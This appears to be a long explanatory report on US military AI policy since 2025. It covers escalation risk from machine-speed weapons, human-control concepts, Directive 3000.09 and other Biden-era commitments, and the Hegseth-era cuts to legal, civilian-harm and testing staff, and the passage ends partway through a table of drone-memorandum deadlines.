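# US military AI policy since 2025: from caution about escalation to speed and adoption

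## How machine speed could cause escalation, and what human control means

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does military tasks that used to need a person's eyes or judgment, such as finding a vehicle in drone footage, ranking targets or steering a missile. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. Since January 2025 the government has rewritten much of its wider policy to make the armed forces adopt AI faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which replaced President Biden's and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its weapons policy.

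Supporters of the change fear that a rival will field these systems first, while critics worry about escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Critics worry most about machine speed, when systems detect, choose and strike targets faster than a person can follow or check. Both camps also talk about human control, but they often mean different things by it.

### An invented encounter at sea

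Suppose an American destroyer is patrolling the South China Sea during a tense week. A Chinese surveillance drone is following it, and a Chinese frigate is 30 kilometres away. Both ships carry defences that can fire without an order. The encounter and its timings are invented.

| Time | What happens | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Years before | Engineers set which movements the destroyer's software treats as an attack, and officials approve the system. | Testers, by trying it on drones that stall and fall; officials, by withholding approval |
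| 06:00 | The destroyer's captain switches the defences to automatic. The frigate's captain does the same. | Either captain, by leaving them on manual |
| 14:00:00 | The drone's engine fails and it drops towards the destroyer. A sensor misreads the fall as an attack dive. | The operator at the console, if he checks the camera at once |
| 14:00:08 | The destroyer fires and destroys the drone. | The same operator, until this moment |
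| 14:00:15 | The frigate's sensors pick up a missile launch. Its software cannot tell that the drone was the target, and it fires two missiles at the destroyer. | The frigate's operator, who has had seven seconds |
| 14:00:50 | One missile hits. | Nobody |
| 14:20 | Fleet commanders on both sides learn of the exchange. Each has a log in which the other side attacked first. | The commanders and their governments, by holding fire while they find out more |

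Only the two operators could have acted during the exchange, and each had less than ten seconds. Every other chance to act came hours or years earlier, or after sailors had died.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

*Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, says that a conflict escalates when it crosses a threshold that at least one party considers significant. The parties need not agree on where the threshold lies, or even that it exists. An earlier RAND study, *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), classifies escalation by the actor's intent and gives a different remedy for each kind.

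The destroyer's shot was accidental escalation, because nobody aboard meant to destroy a drone that was just falling out of the sky. Training, firm rules of engagement and good command and control make such accidents rarer. The frigate's reply was inadvertent escalation if the Chinese officers who had chosen in advance to answer any launch nearby did not realize that Washington would treat missiles fired at a crewed ship as the start of a war. Each side can reduce that risk by telling the other beforehand which acts it would regard as grave. If the United States bombs the frigate's home port that evening as a punishment, it escalates deliberately. The remedy for deliberate escalation is deterrence, because a government holds back if it expects to lose more than it gains or expects the attack to fail.

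These labels depend on intentions that an opponent cannot see. Mazarr and colleagues argue that a government is more likely than not to assume that an opponent who crosses its threshold did so on purpose, especially in a war or an intense crisis. It may then go beyond responding in kind, and once a limit is broken, it is hard to restore without ending the war. An accident can therefore lead to a deliberate war within hours.

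One partial historical parallel is the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed all 290 passengers. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, blames the ship's automated Aegis system for the misidentification, but it also says the crew launched the missile despite conflicting data. The case is therefore poor evidence about machines acting alone. It is much better evidence of how an enemy interprets a mistake. Washington called the shootdown an accident, while Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre".

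The same article describes two drone incidents with different outcomes. In February 2018 Israel destroyed an Iranian drone, bombed the Syrian airbase it had come from, lost an F-16 to Syrian missiles and then struck positions near Damascus, until Russia intervened. Machine speed played no part in that escalation. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft. President Trump ordered a strike but, unlike the two operators in the invented case, had time to change his mind. He cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States used cyber-attacks instead. Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames also suggest that losing a drone provokes milder retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft.

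### Why armed forces want speed

Missile defence is the clearest case. A missile skimming the waves at about the speed of sound appears over a ship's horizon roughly 25 kilometres away, which leaves the crew a little over a minute before it hits. At three times that speed, they have about 25 seconds. In that time someone must notice the missile, confirm that it isn't a friendly aircraft, get permission to fire and launch an interceptor early enough to meet it at a safe distance. If ten missiles arrive together, no crew can do all this by hand. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, therefore exempts supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from the senior review it requires for most autonomous weapons, provided that they target objects and not people.

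Speed helps an attacker too. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets, which it has not published. Bloomberg reporters read it, and according to their account in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, its drafters expect AI to shorten the time between spotting a target and shooting at it. They add that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may force the United States to adopt "completely autonomous systems". *Dangerous Thresholds* found in 2008 that American and Chinese doctrine both valued surprise, speed and deep strikes, and that neither seemed to consider how an adversary might react in a limited war. It concluded that a force with faster weapons can also cross escalation thresholds faster.

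Some of the demand for autonomy has little to do with speed. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, point out that most drones need a continuous link to an operator. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most crash or drift off course. Militaries also want autonomy to save labour, since a single small attack drone in Ukraine can occupy three to six people.

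Still, one side's speed gives the other a reason to automate. The result could be a flash war, in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that a conflict starts or grows before people can intervene. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, compared this to stock trading on the 80,000 Hours podcast. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 9 per cent in five minutes as trading algorithms behaved unexpectedly, with losses that the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts at about $1 trillion. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when a price moves too fast, but battlefields have none, as Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018). The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that without a way to halt the systems on every side, a human in the loop may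 only delay escalation. The comparison with trading is loose, however, because shares change hands in milliseconds, while missiles take time to arrive and a ship carries a limited number of them. There is no flash war on record, and according to a CNAS article (2024), few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorization. That is a fair objection, but people gave the orders in those conflicts, so they are weaker evidence about automated systems that can act without them.

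### In the loop, on the loop, or in advance

When a human is in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. When a human is on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly matches the first arrangement to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons and the second to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

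How much control a human has often depends on the orders rather than the machine. The American company Anduril has advertised its Altius drone, which can find and track targets by itself, as having an operator on the loop. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still made the final decision on whether to attack. An armed force could stop requiring that decision without changing the drone.

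Supervision is also weaker than it sounds, because people who watch a machine that nearly always works come to trust it too much (automation bias) and are bad at catching its rare errors. The Forge describes a 1972 Eastern Airlines flight whose crew became absorbed in a faulty indicator light and did not notice that the autopilot had begun a slow descent. The crew had far more time than the destroyer's operator, who had eight seconds, but the plane crashed, killing 101 people.

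People can also exercise judgment before any target appears. Engineers decide what a weapon may attack, senior officials approve it, and a commander who knows the waters decides when to activate it and over what area. The standard in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", allows this and does not require a person to approve each engagement. The standard has no agreed definition, and American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level changes with the circumstances. As a safeguard, the directive requires a weapon to break off or request the operator's input if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended.

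A judgment made in advance may no longer fit the situation when the weapon acts. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander chose to attack a formation that no longer exists, and the Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one at a time. The destroyer raises a similar problem. Its engineers, the approving officials and its captain all exercised judgment, arguably at appropriate levels, but none of them made a judgment about the falling drone.

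### Weapons, decision support and nuclear command

An official who promises human control may be promising it for one category of system only.

Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A decision-support system analyses data or recommends targets and actions, but a person formally makes the decision. The Defense Department's directive applies only to weapon systems, so it appears not to cover software that only recommends targets. CSIS regards this as the main gap in the policy. Bondar and Mande argue that the important choices are moving into the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs drones, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon system should cover any such software that can select and engage targets without an operator. Just Security is more cautious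 about the remedy but agrees that AI that plans and advises before anyone fires does not fit the current categories well.

The gap affects how reassuring official statements are. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report NDTV carried, that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". That can be true even if an officer approves fifty recommended targets in a few minutes with no means of checking them. The official's statement is also in tension with the doctrine approved in April, which describes future AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", a shift from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. In a fictional account by three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), a flash war ends in a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China, even though neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

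Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, summarised in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy to keep "positive human actions" in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links the provision to an understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the text, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that AI may still be used in early warning and strategic communications.

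A mistake in early warning could do great harm even with a person in charge. In 1983, as Rodriguez recounts in introducing her interview with Scharre, the Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov saw a warning on his screen that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm. Section 1638 is meant to keep AI from undermining nuclear safeguards, but it places no limit on a destroyer's defences or on the software that picks targets for a conventional strike. Either could start a crisis in which a president has to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

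### Acting too slowly and acting wrongly

The destroyer's operator could wait and let a real missile through, or he could let the system fire at something harmless. Let *p* be the chance that the object is attacking, *M* the harm from failing to shoot at an attacker and *W* the harm from shooting wrongly. On a simple calculation of expected harm, he should fire when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). If losing the ship would be nine times as bad as wrongly destroying a drone, he should fire at anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of being an attack. If a wrong shot might bring missiles down on the ship, making the two harms equal, he should hold fire until the chance passes 50 per cent. Ten more seconds of watching may improve his estimate of *p*, or may use up the time in which an interceptor could still work.

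Much of the disagreement over US policy is about the size of these two losses. Bondar and Mande, who want the United States to experiment with autonomy now, write for CSIS that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine. People who worry about escalation answer that *W* has to include the war that a wrong shot might start. The Defense Department's directive accepts some risk of error without setting a numerical limit. Its glossary says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean never engaging targets.

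## What the United States had committed to by January 2025

When President Biden left office on 20 January 2025, the main American commitments on military AI were set out in eight documents. Congress had enacted only one of them, a short statement about nuclear weapons. The president or the Pentagon's leaders could withdraw the other seven without a vote.

### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

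The most detailed rules were in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks reissued on 25 January 2023, replacing the 2012 version. It bound the whole department, including the armed services and operational commands. It covered weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, but not cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

Designers had to meet the directive's human-judgment standard, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets as human involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed". As part of this standard, the directive required that trained operators be able to tell which actions were theirs and which the system would take, see the system's status, and turn its functions on and off by a clear procedure.

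The directive also aimed to make failures rarer and less harmful, because they could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The destroyer's shot at the falling drone would probably qualify. The directive defined failure broadly to include enemy jamming, decoys and human error as well as faulty code. Testing had to match "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", and a cautious official could count a war among those consequences. But the directive never mentioned escalation, and none of its criteria covered how a rival's forces might respond to a mistaken shot.

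Most autonomous weapons, such as a drone swarm that picks out tanks by itself, needed senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, three officials had to agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They checked that the design allowed for human judgment, took account of risks to anything that was not a target, and had passed a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment took the place of the under secretary for research and engineering, and the reviewers looked for evidence instead of plans. This included tests under realistic conditions, adequate training, and proof that engineers could reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaved in unintended ways. If the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings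 later changed so much that the old approval no longer covered it, the process started again.

Four classes of weapon skipped this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected
- supervised defences that protect bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, by engaging objects in sudden or massed attacks
- supervised defences that protect uncrewed vehicles and ships by engaging objects
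- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a beam that stalls an engine.

Exempt weapons still had to meet the human-judgment standard and go through testing and legal review. But because ship defences like the destroyer's were exempt, some of the fastest weapons received the least scrutiny from senior officials.

The deputy secretary could waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the officials responsible for the review requested it. The human-judgment standard still applied after a waiver, but senior officials no longer checked whether the weapon met it.

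The directive did not ban any weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said this to reporters on the day of its release, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. He also called the update "not a major policy change". Its main additions were a working group to prepare the senior reviews, duties for offices created after 2012, and a link to the department's ethical principles for AI. Press accounts have often described the policy as stricter than it was. For example, PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* stated that the 2012 directive "requires humans to be in control of automated weapons".

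Hicks cancelled the 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems by approving a new version, and a successor could replace hers the same way. Congress had required only that it be kept informed. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The fiscal 2025 act added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress did not require notice of waivers until the fiscal 2026 act, according to the Congressional Research Service.

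### Principles for all military AI

Software that only recommends targets appeared to fall outside the directive, but it was subject to five ethical principles that the Pentagon had adopted in February 2020, during President Trump's first term. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the principles applied to both combat and non-combat uses.

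AI had to be "responsible", with people exercising appropriate judgment and care and remaining answerable for the result. It had to be "equitable", which meant minimizing unintended bias, and "traceable", so that relevant staff could understand and audit it. It also had to be "reliable", with well-defined uses and testing throughout its life.

The fifth principle, "governable", matters most for escalation. It committed the Pentagon to AI that could "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to keeping the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that showed unintended behaviour. The principle set no minimum time for disengaging or deactivating a system, so the destroyer's eight seconds could have satisfied it.

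On 26 May 2021 Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leaders and commanders. The Department of Defense (2021) text applied them to "all DoD AI capabilities, of any scale" and set out six tenets for putting them into practice:

| Tenet | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Governance | Clear policies, oversight and accountability |
| Warfighter trust | Training, testing, real-time monitoring and feedback from users |
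| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Risk management from design through purchase and use |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI written into the requirements for new systems |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Work with allies, universities and industry, including on international norms |
| Workforce | Recruitment and training of people who understand responsible AI |

The tenets were mostly instructions to build an organization. Hicks gave a new working council 150 days, until October 2021, to finish a detailed plan. The Pentagon released the plan in June 2022, as Edwards (2022) reported in *Pentagon launches strategy for responsible AI implementation*.

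The principles and the tenets did not create an approval step like the directive's senior review. Hicks added one for weapons in 2023, when she reissued the directive and required the senior reviewers to check AI-enabled weapons against both the principles and the 2022 plan. A program that ranked targets for an officer had to follow the same principles, but it did not need prior approval from a panel of senior officials.

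A defense secretary could withdraw the principles or the memorandum. Removing the principles from weapons policy would also have required amending the directive, which reprinted all five.

### The two nuclear pledges

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, published that October, set out the administration's nuclear policy and listed reducing the risk of nuclear war among its goals. In it, the department pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

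On a natural reading, the word "informing" widens the pledge to protect the role of people who judge warnings of an attack, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, as well as those who carry out a launch order. Under this pledge, an early-warning centre could use AI but could not let it replace a person whose judgment was critical to what the president was told.

*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that states still had no shared understanding of "in the loop" in nuclear matters. A new president could also easily replace the pledge. A posture review lets a new president set out nuclear policy, and it guides decisions only "while it remains in place", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Five Things Everyone Should Know About the Nuclear Posture Review*.

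Congress put a related commitment into law in December 2024, weeks after Biden and Xi's understanding in Lima. Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 is a statement of US policy, although its title in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, begins "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion. It says AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The safeguards include the principle of positive human action, the functioning of the weapons, and checks that an order is genuine.

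The law's supporters described it in stronger terms than its text uses. The Center for AI Policy summarized it as directing that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", and Encode claimed that it ensures final authorization stays with humans. But the law says "should not", which is weaker than "shall not", the usual wording of a prohibition. The human-action principle in section 1638 also covers only carrying out the president's decision, while the posture review covered informing it too. Congress had therefore put the narrower commitment into law, which is more durable than a posture review.

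### The Political Declaration

The United States also tried to persuade other governments to adopt rules like its own. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, it announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Steene and Jenks (2023) discuss each of its ten measures in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene was a Pentagon official who had helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks was a legal adviser to the US Army.

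The measures applied to all military AI, including decision-support systems and even payroll software. Endorsing states were to:

- adopt principles for responsible AI and check that its use would comply with international law
- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications"
- minimize unintended bias and take appropriate care
- make development methods and data auditable by their own defence staff
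- train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias
- give each system well-defined uses, test it throughout its life and build in safeguards against failure.

Much of this was existing Pentagon policy in a form that other governments could endorse. Steene and Jenks trace the bias measure to the 2020 principles and cite Directive 3000.09's reviews as an example of senior oversight. The safeguards measure closely follows the 2020 principle that AI be "governable". As an example of such a safeguard, Steene and Jenks describe a space rocket that monitors itself and self-destructs if something goes wrong, faster than a person could act. This kind of automation works only if the software detects the error. The destroyer's software had mistaken a fall for an attack, so it would not have stopped itself.

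None of the ten measures required a human in the loop, mentioned nuclear weapons or set up a way for rivals to communicate in a crisis. According to a US fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote, better information, delivered faster by AI, "could help avoid unintended escalation". That is plausible when AI gives a president more time to think, but less convincing when two ships' defences are firing automatically.

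Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023, and 47 had done so later that month (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). The total was 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted delegates from 60 countries to plan three working groups (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). On 27 November 2024, the Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states, which did not include China or Russia.

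Endorsing the declaration created no new legal obligation, and any government could withdraw. In October 2024, however, the White House instructed American agencies to follow it, which gave it some force within the United States.

### NSM-25 and its companion framework

That instruction came in a framework accompanying NSM-25, Biden's national security memorandum on AI. Both were dated 24 October 2024, less than three months before he left office. They bound the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that used AI in national security systems.

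AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) reproduces the public text of NSM-25. The memorandum required military use of AI to stay "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Agency heads had to monitor and reduce nine kinds of risk, including physical harm, poor performance, enemy manipulation and operators who did not understand a system's limits. Escalation between states was not one of the nine, although NSM-25 had a classified annex.

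The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) turned these general duties into rules. It prohibited nine uses of AI, most of which concerned civil liberties. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone.

The list also limited the use of AI in military operations. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI without a clear warning to readers. They also could not remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions, which made the 2022 pledge a direct prohibition.

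The framework left AI in weapons to Directive 3000.09 and set minimum safeguards for other "high-impact" uses. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, safety or rights. Software that recommends targets could easily meet that test, and was presumed to meet it if it labelled someone a terrorist to inform a decision affecting that person's safety. These safeguards partly filled the gap that Bondar and Mande identify in the weapons policy.

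Before using such software, an agency had to assess its risks, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and take steps against automation bias. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. But each agency decided which of its systems were high-impact. Agencies also had 180 days to begin following the safeguards, until 22 April 2025, three months into the next presidency, so in January 2025 this part of the framework had largely yet to be carried out.

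An agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards for renewable periods of up to a year. One permitted reason was that a safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to justify the waiver in writing and tell the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The officer could not waive the bans on prohibited uses. Breaking Defense (2024) concluded that the two documents regulated sensitive uses of AI more than they banned them, "without getting in the way of rapid progress in the tech race with China".

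Neither document gave anyone a right that a court could enforce. Senior officials on the National Security Council's Deputies Committee could amend the framework, and a later president could rescind NSM-25, as Trump did in June 2026.

### The push for speed before 2025

The officials who wrote these safeguards also wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Defense Secretary Mark Esper said in the Pentagon's 2020 release announcing its ethical principles that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI" to "prevail on future battlefields".

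In August 2023 Hicks, who signed both the 2021 memorandum and the 2023 directive, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of relatively cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. It was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The directive did not exempt Replicator, so any attack drone in the programme that chose its own targets would have needed both senior reviews, or a waiver, within the same period.

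The Pentagon's Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy followed in November 2023. It called for the department to deliver AI quickly and at scale, and its goals included faster "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

NSM-25 warned that without "responsible speed", the United States "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". Biden gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 30 days to form a working group on buying AI, and the group had 210 days to recommend changes that would speed up purchases and help companies with little experience of government contracts to compete. He also told agencies to speed up the approval of AI for national security systems and asked their AI chiefs to consider a quicker process for acquiring and delivering it. In the text that AGORA reproduces, these orders usually come with a condition. For instance, the working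 group was to speed up purchases "while maintaining appropriate checks to mitigate safety risks".

### Who could cancel each commitment

The table shows the position on 20 January 2025.

| Commitment | Legal rank | Subject | Who could revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon directive | Human judgment, testing and senior review for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The defense secretary or deputy secretary, who had to notify Congress within 30 days |
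| Ethical principles (2020) | Defense secretary's memorandum, repeated in the directive | All Pentagon AI | The defense secretary, who would also have had to amend the directive |
| Responsible-AI memorandum (2021) | Deputy secretary's memorandum | Six tenets for applying the principles | The defense secretary or deputy secretary |
| Nuclear Posture Review pledge (2022) | Statement of executive policy | A human in the loop for informing and executing nuclear decisions | The president, for example through a new review |
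| Political Declaration (2023) | Non-binding international declaration | Responsible use of all military AI | The president, by withdrawing US endorsement |
| NSM-25 (2024) | Presidential memorandum | Adoption of AI and management of its risks in national security | The president |
| Companion framework (2024) | White House policy issued under NSM-25 | Prohibited uses, and safeguards for high-impact uses | The president; the Deputies Committee could amend it |
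| Section 1638 (2024) | Statement of policy in an act of Congress | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out a president's decision | Congress, by passing a new law |

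## 2025: the AI Action Plan and the first orders to move faster

### The January orders

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI across the government and the economy. According to notes in the U.S. Code, he did so through Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders.

The better-known Executive Order 14179 followed three days later. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for that goal. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind any of it that hindered that goal, as far as the law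 allowed. Where that would take time, agencies had to offer "all available exemptions" in the meantime.

The review could cover little of the existing policy on military AI. Five of the eight commitments that Trump inherited were older than Biden's order, so they could not have been adopted under it: Directive 3000.09, the ethical principles, the 2021 memorandum on responsible AI, the 2022 nuclear pledge and the Political Declaration. Only Congress could change a sixth, section 1638 on nuclear safeguards. The review could cover the other two, NSM-25 and its companion framework, because Biden's order had called for a national security memorandum on AI.

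Executive Order 14179 names neither document, and Trump left NSM-25 in place until June 2026. The instruction about exemptions may have had an effect sooner, because agencies had to begin following the framework's safeguards in April 2025, and an official who wanted a waiver could cite the order.

### Lawyers, civilian harm and testing

The Pentagon's first changes were to its staff. On 21 February 2025 Hegseth removed the judge advocates general of the Army and the Air Force, the top uniformed lawyers in those services, and asked for nominees to fill their posts and the Navy's. He said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as roadblocks to a president's orders. NPR (2025) described the judge advocates general as the lawyers who keep the military within the laws of armed conflict.

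Hegseth replaced the people without cutting their posts, so staff numbers don't reflect the change. Military lawyers advise commanders on strikes and carry out legal reviews of new weapons, including those that Directive 3000.09 requires. The dismissals changed none of those requirements, but a lawyer who has just seen two superiors lose their jobs may be slower to object.

The Pentagon next cut its work on civilian harm mitigation, its term for planning operations to spare civilians and investigating strikes that may have killed them. A policy office handled the rules, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained commands and gave them tools. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that officials received an order on the administration's first day to plan the center's "disestablishment". Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that employees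 of the policy office learned in early March that both the office and the center would close.

Congress had required the center by law, so Hegseth could not formally abolish it. Its staff instead fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, a team shrank from ten people to one, although ProPublica found that the command later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the campaign against Iran.

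The Pentagon gave no formal reason because it never announced a decision. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary had proposed major changes in February 2025. According to Just Security, they asked Hegseth to eliminate the center and rescind the department's instruction on civilian harm. By April 2026 he had announced nothing, but officials had stopped funding a database of civilian harm and ended steering committee meetings, and many of the staff had left or been reassigned. Unnamed officials told Stars and Stripes that the administration wanted commanders to concentrate on "lethality", while an unnamed Army official quoted in Military.com's *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) called the change streamlining.

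The programme had problems before Trump returned. The DoD Office of Inspector General blamed slow hiring and weak oversight for some of its delays, and the steering committee did not decide until December 2024 which offices would lead the work. Still, by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the programme's eleven objectives. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command during Trump's first term, told NPR that the work began then and that heavy civilian casualties can undermine a military mission.

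AI took over some of the work. The center used Maven, the Pentagon's main AI platform for commanders, to build a fuller picture of civilians in a war zone, and a defence official told The Intercept that this gave them a "better layer of protection". The center also built an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time civilian assessments took by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. That figure does not measure accuracy. The NSM-25 framework still required testing and trained overseers for AI estimates of civilian casualties, but Hegseth's department was losing some of the people best able to do the testing and oversight.

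On 27 May Hegseth cut staff at the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of major weapons. In a memorandum quoted by Military Times (2025), he blamed redundant and non-essential functions for "affecting our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems". He also expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

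A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order. Hegseth allowed it 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Two other counts of the civilian posts start higher but also end at 30. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 89 authorized posts in May 2025, while Senator Warren's office (2026) cites the same audit for a figure of 126. By January 2026, the authorized total in GAO's table had risen again to 45, about half its May 2025 figure.

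The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some outside their expertise, and had trouble getting test data for about two months after work on a support contract stopped. They feared that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. These views come from staff who had lost most of their colleagues, but GAO itself concluded that effective oversight would be difficult if the shortages continued.

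The testing office and the civilian protection center lost a far larger share of their staff than Hegseth sought to cut across the department. Defense One (2026) reports that he set out to cut 5 to 8 per cent of the department's civilian workforce and that 78,000 civilian employees left in 2025. By GAO's count, the testing office lost two-thirds of its authorized civilian posts in a month, and the civilian protection center lost more than three-quarters of its staff in a year. The department-wide reduction does not explain cuts that deep. Hegseth said he cut the testing office because he thought it slowed the delivery of weapons.

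Directive 3000.09 still required autonomous weapons to be tested under realistic conditions before fielding, but fewer independent testers remained to challenge a military service's claim that its weapon had passed.

### The July drone memorandum

On 10 July Hegseth ordered the armed forces to buy small drones much faster. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), he complained that adversaries made millions of cheap drones a year while American units lacked them. The memorandum rescinded two policies, which Breaking Defense identified as 2021 guidance on implementing a law against buying or operating drones from certain foreign entities, and a 2022 memorandum on when units could buy small drones with a government purchase card. The law stayed in force, and the new purchases had to comply with it.

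The larger change was that colonels and Navy captains could now approve small drones for use, and buy, test and train with them. "Small" meant drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), including prototypes and models that troops built themselves. After testing, the first general or admiral above those officers could approve large purchases of American drones. Hegseth exempted small drones from most airworthiness rules and from the joint training standards. He gave the boards that approve arming a drone 30 days to answer a request, and wanted battery certifications finished within a week.

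The memorandum set these dates, some of them as a number of days from signature:

| Date | What had to happen |
|---|---|
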